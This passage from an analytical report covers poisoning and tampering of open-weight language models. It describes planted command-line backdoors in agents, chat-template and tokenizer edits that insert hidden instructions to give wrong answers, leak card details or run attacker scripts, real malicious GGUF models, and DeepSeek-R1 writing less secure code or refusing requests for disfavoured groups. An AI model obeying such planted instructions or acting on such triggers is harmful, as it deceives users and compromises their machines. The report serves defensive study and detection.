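The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then trained each model to act as a command-line agent using only clean data, first with examples of good answers, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with command-line tasks that a program could check.

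They compared two triggers. One was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on machines at that company. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others looked like ordinary technical texts, such as notes on a software change, and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command.

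The plain statements worked much better. The table shows their results after all later training, averaged over three runs. In the "32 attempts" columns, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Model size | File path, 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
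| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With imitated conversations, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was only 3.2% for file paths and 0.0% for the rare string, even with 32 attempts. The success rate was almost the same for file paths that had never appeared in the poison, so the trigger did not depend on memorized paths. Models trained without poison never produced the command.

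The runs behind these averages differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The increase with model size is clear for file paths, but three sizes with three runs each are weak evidence of how a much larger model would behave.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the 4-billion model with the rare string. These are single runs:

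| Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The lowest share corresponds to 2,500 documents. At a rate of 1.4%, about 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger produced the command at least once, while the same tasks without the trigger never did, so the backdoor existed but was very weak. The smallest dose did slightly better than one 20 times as large, probably by chance. The researchers did not test the more effective file-path trigger at this size and dose.

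### Whether poison survives later training

Most people use models that have been fine-tuned, so poison in the pretraining data matters to them only if its effect survives fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic fine-tuning, but they continued pretraining some of the models that switched to German, using clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but three cases were too few to establish a rule.

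In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor became stronger after fine-tuning began. The 4-billion-parameter model responded to the file-path trigger on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and on 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning. The two later stages made little difference. The base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, so it could seldom act on the association. Testing only the base model would therefore have greatly understated the danger.

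Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of a planted preference when fine-tuned on clean conversations, whereas in the agent experiments larger models kept more of the poison. They wrote short passages favoring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, and trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing up to 0.1% of such text. With 0.1% poisoned text, the largest base model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

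The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short passages for each pair of names, while Hu and colleagues generated widely varied documents about one rule. The web contains plenty of other text about Boeing and Airbus, but nothing else about the attacker's command. Fine-tuning on conversations may also weaken a habit of answering in a certain way while leaving a stated "fact" intact, which is how Hu and colleagues explain the failure of their imitated conversations. Neither developers nor attackers can be sure whether poison will survive clean fine-tuning.

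### From the experiments to released models

Large open-weight models have many times more parameters than the models in these experiments, and their developers train them on far more text. The effect on an attacker depends on whether poisoning requires a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. If 2,500 documents are always enough for a weak backdoor like the one in the last row of the table, an attacker using comments would need to try to post on about 1.9 million pages, at the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated. That would be a large spam campaign. If the attack instead needs 0.0005% of the tokens, the attacker would need 50 million tokens, or about 250,000 documents of the same length, and would have to try about 190 million pages, which would be very hard to do unnoticed.

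Souly and colleagues provide good evidence that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, but only for simple behaviors and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Their figure of 250 documents is not a general threshold. When Hu and colleagues used 250, the finished agents never produced the command in any of five runs across all three model sizes. Hu and colleagues' documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' study. Hu and colleagues' weakest successful attack used 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the other study. A similar volume of text therefore had a far smaller effect when the behavior was more complicated and had to survive later training.

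In three of their other runs, neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data explains the results. Each run used 50,000 documents with the rare string, and larger models had larger datasets. The success rate in 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. If the number mattered, the rates should be similar. If the share mattered, the smallest model should have the highest rate, because its data had the largest share of poison. With one run for each size, chance may explain much of the difference. For complicated behaviors, nobody can yet extrapolate with confidence to a model a hundred times larger.

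The experiments also differ from an actual attack because both teams added their poison after the point at which a developer would have filtered the data. Long strings of random tokens are easy to recognize, and a text-quality filter could remove many of them. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. The plain technical statements that worked best for Hu and colleagues resemble those claims more than gibberish, so they might also survive, but the researchers did not test this. Comments are also a poor substitute for whole documents, because those in the web study averaged only 37.5 words and the surrounding page would dilute them.

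These obstacles apply to an outsider who posts text on the web and hopes that a developer collects it. Someone who supplies fine-tuning data has a much easier task because the datasets are smaller and pass through fewer filters. Developers often buy this data from contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, although few researchers have studied how practical this would be. The maker of a derivative model can also poison it deliberately, adding to any poisoning that survives from the original model's pretraining.

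### What a downloader can detect

A downloader who doesn't have the training data has to examine the model itself, and ordinary evaluation does little to detect poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On tasks without the trigger, the finished agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

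One approach tries to extract the poisoned training data from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often memorize their poisoned examples. Their scanner gives the model only the opening of its chat template, collects the text it generates under 510 different settings, and searches that text for repeated phrases. It then checks whether any of these phrases changes the model's internal activity the way triggers tend to. The user doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner for open-weight models.

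The method assumes that the model learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, where the poison makes up a large part of a small dataset. Memorized examples may be much harder to recover when 250 poisoned documents are spread through billions of tokens. Even when a model was poisoned in fine-tuning, the poison does not always appear in its output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simpler version of the first step on a backdoor involving Harry Potter, and only one of 512 short generated texts was related to it.

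Another approach is to guess the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, also by fine-tuning. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried the list on these models, and ranked the candidates by how often each produced the harmful behavior. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. A real user could include the trigger only by luck and would also need to know which behavior to look for. Automated searches that constructed triggers from the model's gradients never found the planted one. They found strings that made the model misbehave in general, but many models without a backdoor also misbehave when given such strings.

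A user can therefore find some backdoors, but a failed search doesn't show that a model has none. With a fully open release, outsiders can also search the training data, but Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can study the same data and test their text against the published filters before posting it.

### A poisoned document and a compromised dependency

Attackers can use expired domains to compromise software as well as data. Carlini and colleagues note that criminals had already spread malware by buying expired domains from which websites were still loading JavaScript libraries. As with the abandoned account names on Hugging Face, people kept trusting an address after its owner had changed.

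A hash can detect the substitution in all of these cases, but it is less useful for web data than for software packages. A mismatched hash on a package probably means something is wrong, whereas web pages and images often change for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A developer who required matching hashes would have to discard most of the images. Hashes also can't detect a comment that was malicious from the start.

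An attacker has less control over a model than over a library. Malicious code in a package usually runs in every program that calls it, and the attacker can test it beforehand. Someone who poisons web text has to wait until a developer collects it, filters it, trains a model and releases it, and may never find out whether the attack worked. This uncertainty also makes investigation harder. Engineers could read the xz Utils backdoor once they knew of it, but a poisoned document found in a training set may have had no effect, as in the failed runs with 100 documents. To find out, the developer would have to test the finished model with the right trigger, and most users could not even look for the document.

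Protections against poisoned models and compromised software libraries are most alike when the model has to act through other software. A poisoned agent's command can do harm only if a computer runs it. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating agents, giving them few permissions, and requiring approval for risky commands. These measures also limit the damage from a compromised library, and they work even when nobody knows the trigger. They don't protect against a planted false claim, which does harm when a person reads the answer and believes it.

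## Biased behavior and how to tell it from poisoning

A false or one-sided answer does not prove that someone poisoned the model. The text a developer collected or the rules it followed can also slant a model, making it consistently favor one side or serve some people worse. The right response depends on the cause. A company that suspects a backdoor should stop using the model. If the slant comes from ordinary web text, switching to a competing model may not help, because that model probably learned from similar text.

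The table lists four possible causes. A sibling model shares part of the suspect model's history, such as its base model or fine-tuning data.

| Cause | Who wanted the slant | Typical pattern | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | Nobody involved in making the model | Gradual differences between languages and subjects | The same slant in unrelated models that learned from similar text |
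| Developer's policy | The developer, perhaps under legal pressure | Refusals and stock answers on certain subjects | Written rules or fine-tuning data; a base model without the slant |
| Flooding by outsiders | A propagandist | Particular claims, mostly where other text is scarce | The campaign's text in the training data; a sibling that never saw it and lacks the slant |
| Planted backdoor | An attacker | A large change when a specific trigger appears | Poisoned examples in the data; a sibling that never saw them and ignores the trigger |

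These signs can mislead. A sharp trigger suggests a backdoor, but a developer's rule about one person's name can look just as sharp, and some of the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted seldom worked. Evidence of intent has to come from documents or laws, since motives can't be read from a model's weights. Training records would help most, but few developers publish them. As *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) points out, a developer's home region affects its data, languages and moderation rules all at once, so the causes are hard to separate from outside.

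### Slant from skewed data

Governments that control their press publish a lot of freely available text, which developers collect along with other training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

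To test the effect, Waight and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 13B additional training on 6,400 of these documents. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time. They could not retrain commercial models, so they compared those models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine raters, not told which answer was which, judged the Chinese one more favorable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the gap was large even for American models, at 88.2% for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o in a separate automated comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI have no obvious reason to favor Beijing only in Chinese, so skewed data is the more likely cause. Solomon Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, later repeated the audits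 on current models and found the same gap in every one.

Data can become more skewed without anyone intending it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines state-funded and state-run media in English web crawls. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share jumped after 2024 mostly because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers while the controlled outlets remained available. State media of both kinds made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a multilingual dataset.

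A model's national affiliation is weak evidence of intent. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. When prompted in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly.

### Slant from a developer's policy

Chinese law requires AI services to restrict politically sensitive content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) distinguishes these restrictions from bias inherited from data, because companies impose them under government orders.

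The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured how often Chinese models agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Its latest evaluation to include this measure, published in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. An earlier 2025 evaluation, published by CAISI's parent institute, NIST, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American reference models did. CAISI enlarged its question set between the two evaluations, so the scores are not directly comparable.

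CAISI's evaluations of newer Chinese models do not include a political score. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered safeguards and resistance to hijacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. The 26% figure is a year old and describes a model that Moonshot has since replaced.

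The gap between Chinese and English does not identify the cause, because Chinese training text is more slanted and a developer might also enforce a rule mainly in the language of its home market. Refusals are somewhat better evidence of a policy, since a model that had only absorbed propaganda would probably repeat it. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), an audit for the ratings company NewsGuard, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. However, those refusals may come from filters outside the model, which a person who downloads the weights doesn't get.

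American models can refuse in a similar pattern. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five requested protest flyers about Donald Trump and none of the five about Xi Jinping. One refusal included a statement that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. A general tendency to follow local law could produce this result without any policy on Xi.

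A model's slant can also extend well beyond the subjects that a regulator cares about. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question concerned. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models had trouble removing such messaging. People who use a derived model may therefore still get messaging that its developer tried to remove.

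Some developers document how they filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains why Russian state propaganda and domains under EU sanctions were removed from the training data of a multilingual model. Users may disagree with the decision, but they don't have to infer it from the model's answers.

### Propaganda aimed at training data

The best-known attempt to influence models from outside is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and had about 150 sites by early 2025. The sites attract few human readers, so several research groups concluded that the network was publishing for AI systems, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

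In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, disputed the figure. It criticized NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, using obscure questions, and counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. The study tested four chatbots from locations in Britain and Switzerland, repeating 13 questions to get 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 (8%), almost all of them answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The study concludes that the chatbots used Pravda sites because they lacked better sources, and that grooming had little effect.

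The two explanations are less opposed than the study suggests, because a propagandist can succeed by filling a gap that nobody else has filled. In both tests, the chatbots could also search the web, so their answers may reflect that day's search results and tell users of open-weight models little about what the weights contain. The same limitation applies to a newer and more reassuring test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). It used false narratives that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, probably too late for most of the models' training data.

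DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closer to examining weights. The lab, part of the Atlantic Council, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of known propaganda articles and checked whether the model continued with the original text. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl, the public web archive that many developers use, had stored that article at least 17 times.

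The results for other campaigns were mixed. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the lab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Common Crawl saved many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, without their text, because the text appeared only after a browser ran a script, which the crawler does not do. Press releases that circulated on the network's sites did not need a script, and Llama reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word and gave phone numbers and addresses from others. The lab could not run the test on the Pravda network because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. Common Crawl had stored 37 English Pravda pages by November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

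DFRLab expects those pages to "almost certainly skew" future models and cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. That finding is a poor guide here because training data contains an enormous amount of other writing about the war, whereas a nonsense trigger has little or no other text to counter it. Forty thousand pages are about 0.002% of the two billion in a single monthly crawl. A model that reproduces an article from its first sentence has memorized the text, but it may not assert the article's claims when a user asks about Ukraine. The evidence so far shows that state propaganda can get into weights, but nobody has yet shown that the Pravda network changed a released model's answers without web search.

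### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This behavior could fit several of the four causes. It closely resembles a backdoor because irrelevant words trigger dangerous output.

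The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and told the model who it was working for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They paired each task with 121 combinations of organization and place, including one with neither, and sent each resulting prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They ran the full weights themselves to rule out the effect of any filter in DeepSeek's app. A second language model scored the security of each program from 1 to 5.

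Without political or other context in the prompt, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. The rate rose to 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43% (8.2 percentage points). Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45% of requests to write programs for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always fulfilled them. In some of these cases, R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal.

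CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish a cause, but considers it unlikely that R1 was deliberately trained to write insecure code. It prefers an explanation based on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behavior changes its behavior on unrelated tasks. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Party's values, and R1 may have learned to associate these names with something bad, which had the unintended effect of making its code less secure.

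The pattern fits this account better than a backdoor. Several related names had an effect, and the change was modest, whereas an attacker would normally want a more reliable effect. A saboteur who valued deniability might settle for less, though, and DeepSeek has not published the training data that could rule this out. The association could also come from pretraining and have nothing to do with Party policy, if web text links certain groups with conflict or crime. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State among its test phrases, which could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but it does not report the rate for that phrase.

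DeepSeek made R1-distill-llama-70B by training an existing Llama model on R1's responses, and the distilled model often showed even stronger biases than R1. The association can therefore pass through R1's answers, but this does not show how R1 acquired it. Comparing R1 with its own base model would be more useful. If the base model did not show the effect, the later training would be the likely source.

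The size of the effect is also uncertain. Each combination of organization and place had 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. With 120 combinations compared against the baseline, a few would look significant by chance, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. The judging model agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sample programs. Random judging errors would tend to hide a real difference, but errors that depended on the political words could create a false one. The consistent results for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong make chance a less likely explanation.

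### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even complete training records might not explain a slant. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another's apparently unrelated outputs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure:

1. The experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue sequences of random numbers.
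2. A filter removes every output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The experimenter fine-tunes a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. Asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

A reviewer who read the student model's training data would find only numbers. Harmful traits can also spread this way. Student models trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers produced harmful output, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

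Subliminal learning occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same underlying model, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper. The mechanism is unclear, but one proposal is that raising the probability of one token in a model also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens. A preference for cats would then slightly change which numbers the teacher generates, and training on those numbers would push a student with the same weights toward the same preference. A different model would have different links between tokens. Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for the bias in R1's distilled model, which started from Llama. That model probably learned the bias from the visible content of R1's answers.

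On model hubs, however, people often fine-tune a model on text from another version of the same model, which meets the condition. Whether a trait would pass in practice depends on the details. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a cheap and common method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains two small matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r sets how much the addition can express, and α sets its strength. Traits passed best at intermediate ranks and did not pass at all when the researchers trained every weight. The opening instructions also affected how often a trait appeared. An Alibaba Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at rank 32, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% with none. An attacker who could not control how others fine-tune and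 run a model would find this an unreliable way to spread a trait.

### Biased defaults in a library

A software library can be biased too. Its defaults may assume that users write in English, or may send requests to the maintainer's own paid service. In a political example, the maintainer of the JavaScript package node-ipc added code in March 2022 that looked up a computer's location and overwrote its files if it was in Russia or Belarus. The code was partly disguised, but other programmers decoded it and found the location check, the two countries and the command that destroyed the files. The package's history showed which versions contained the code, so users could return to an earlier one.

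Developers can read a library's code to find out what a default is, when it applies and how to change it, though not always why someone chose it. They can't read R1's weights this way. CrowdStrike had to estimate the effect of mentioning Tibet from thousands of programs, and a developer who wanted to remove that effect would not know which weights to change.

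## Tampering with weights, templates and other model files

People can also change a model after its developer has trained it. Open licenses allow this, and every derivative is made this way. The change becomes tampering when the publisher conceals it from users. A false claim about a model's origin misleads users in the same way, as when an attacker put OpenAI's model card on the malware that HiddenLayer found.

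"Abliteration" is an edit that takes little compute. It finds the direction in a model's weights that carries refusal and subtracts it, so that the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July 2026. These models may help criminals, but their labels tell users what has changed. The same edit would be tampering if the model were presented as the original.

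A model's label may also describe a change truthfully but incompletely. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery that any model with edited weights can carry a backdoor, and that people who download such weights without checking them most often do so to get an abliterated model. Users expect an abliterated model to differ from the original, so a difference won't alarm them.

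The table lists the main kinds of tampering. In each case the attacker also needs a way to publish the model, such as an account on a hub.

| Target | What the attacker needs | Change on disk | Check that can notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | A text editor | A few lines of text | Comparison with the developer's template | Real attacks, found in November 2026 |
| Tokenizer | A text editor | As little as one vocabulary entry | Comparison with the developer's tokenizer | Demonstrations |
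| Computation graph | Knowledge of the model's structure | Extra operations in the graph | Comparison with the developer's graph | Demonstrations |
| A few weights | The original weights and hardware for training | A tiny share of the numbers | Comparison with the original weights | Demonstrations |
| Behavior, through covert fine-tuning | Training examples and hardware | Changed weights, as after any fine-tuning | Monitoring of what the model does | Demonstrations |
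| Behavior after quantization | Control of the full-precision release | Weights that look normal until someone quantizes them | Tests of the quantized version | Demonstrations |

### Chat templates with a hidden instruction

A chat template is one of the easiest parts of a release to alter. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, published in July 2025, was the first to demonstrate such an attack, and did so on a single model. The company also found that a repository could display a clean template online while the downloaded file contained a different one.

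*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. It used the GGUF format, which packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file. Developers usually release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the GGUF versions that people run on their own machines. An attacker can therefore take a genuine model, change the template and upload the result the same way thousands of honest volunteers upload theirs.

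The altered template works like this:

T′(m) = π + T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T is the original template, τ is the trigger phrase and π is the attacker's instruction. The tampered template puts π, which the user never sees, at the start of the text, before any instructions from the company running the model. Developers train models to give instructions in that position the most authority, so the model follows π.

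In the main experiment, the trigger was a polite request for precision, and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger.

| Model family | Accuracy, original template | Accuracy, altered template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
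| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| gpt-oss | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Mean of all 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The wrong answers sounded as confident as the right ones. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model answered priest with the original template, but doctor with the altered template and the trigger.

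When either the trigger or the altered template was missing, accuracy differed from the baseline by only 1.7 percentage points on average. As the formula shows, both templates produce exactly the same text without the trigger, so the altered one cannot affect the answer and testers would notice nothing. Any remaining difference must come from output variability or, where the researchers added the trigger to the original template, from the extra words.

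A second attack made models insert the attacker's web address into their answers. It succeeded on average 90% of the time for visible links, 81% for links hidden in the formatting and 67% for encoded links. No model produced the address in the other three conditions. Fogel and colleagues also repeated their tests on three of the models using llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four inference engines (programs that run models). Success rates differed from those with llama.cpp by less than 5% on average, because every engine runs the template before passing the conversation to the model.

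The consequences are worse for an agent. A shopping agent with an altered template sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 60.9% of triggered cases with a Mistral model, 68.9% with gpt-oss-20b and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute Qwen's lower rate to its reasoning, which often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens before finishing. They don't regard this as a safety feature.

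Defenses against malicious instructions in web pages and emails mostly failed, because the template adds its instruction elsewhere. On another set of tasks, one defense reduced the Mistral model's rate from 83.0% to 36.2% but left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scanners raised no warnings because they look for malware and unsafe code, and the template contained neither. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither company had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

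A user can detect a tampered template by comparing it with the one in the developer's own repository. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) recommends doing this before deployment. An attacker can disguise the added lines but can't make the two files match. Companies and volunteers often customize templates for good reasons, however, so many harmless models would also fail the comparison, and someone has to review the differences as in ordinary code review. If the template has been tampered with, the user can restore the developer's version without retraining the model.

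An attacker can also split a change between two files so that neither looks suspicious alone. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split one between a settings file and a script that handles a model's prompts and answers, and tested the pair with 15 models. Their attack also needs a secret key on the victim's machine while the model runs. An attacker who can only publish files would have no obvious way to put it there.

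### Template attacks found on Hugging Face

Early searches found little sign that anyone was using the method. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, examined GGUF files for the software company Splunk, starting from a list of 156,838 models in January 2026. After removing duplicates, Hodgkinson had about 50 distinct templates worth reading. All were harmless, and Hodgkinson called the attack "plausible but currently unexploited". *Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit of about 185,000 models, reported four templates that manipulated a model's answers without running code. Its clearest example comes from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment.

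Real attacks came to light in November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two publishers. Three of them, from an account called timdedid, had templates that responded to a trigger phrase by inserting a fake system message. The message instructed any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

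The other two came from an account called Mir2k and combined a template with conventional malware. The publisher had appended a Windows program to each model file that could control the victim's computer. GGUF loaders ignore anything after the last block of weights, so the program did nothing by itself. On November 26 the publisher changed both templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command that unpacked and started the program. The safetensors loader rejects files with such extra bytes, but a malicious template works equally well alongside safetensors weights.

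The "2400+ victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The attacks also worked only if the victim ran the command in the model's answer or gave the model access to a command line. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 received the malware without the template that starts it. The number of infected computers is unknown and may be small.

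Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, according to KIberblick's German report *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). KIberblick found one of the files still available in Ollama's model library, where the page showed 173 downloads. It identified the copy by its hash, without opening the model. Hashes are very effective for finding more copies of a known bad file, but they could not have revealed the first one.

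### Tokenizers and computation graphs

The tokenizer also turns the model's output back into text by looking up each number in a list. Someone who edits that list can change the text without changing which numbers the model chooses. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, HiddenLayer, May 2026) demonstrated this by altering one entry at a time. One edit sent web addresses through an attacker's server, another replaced a harmless command with one that deleted a file, and a third followed every tool call the model made with a second call that sent passwords and access keys to the attacker.

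The tokenizer edit works with the safetensors, ONNX and GGUF formats. Fine-tuning normally reuses the existing tokenizer, so the edit survives and people who build on the model pass it on. NVIDIA had described a similar weakness in 2024. According to ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers*, no public scanner for such edits existed at the time of HiddenLayer's report.

Divyanshu calls this kind of tampering easy to overlook, and the weight files in a safetensors release would still match the developer's hashes. But it is easier to catch than a backdoor in one respect, because the altered entry has no trigger. It takes effect whenever the model uses that token, so a tester who inspects the agent's actual commands should soon see the wrong one. In HiddenLayer's example, the model's reply named the command that deleted the file. Few developers change an existing vocabulary without a reason, so comparing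 the tokenizer with the original should also produce fewer false alarms than comparing templates.

The computation graph is the list of operations that a model performs on its input. Some formats, including ONNX, store it with the weights. ShadowLogic, a technique that HiddenLayer published in 2024, adds operations that detect a trigger and change the model's output. HiddenLayer later used the technique on an agent to redirect web addresses in tool calls. The attack can leave the weights unchanged, so hashing the weights alone would not detect it. A reviewer can list the operations and compare them with the original graph, although a large graph is much harder to read than a chat template.

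### Edits to a small share of the weights

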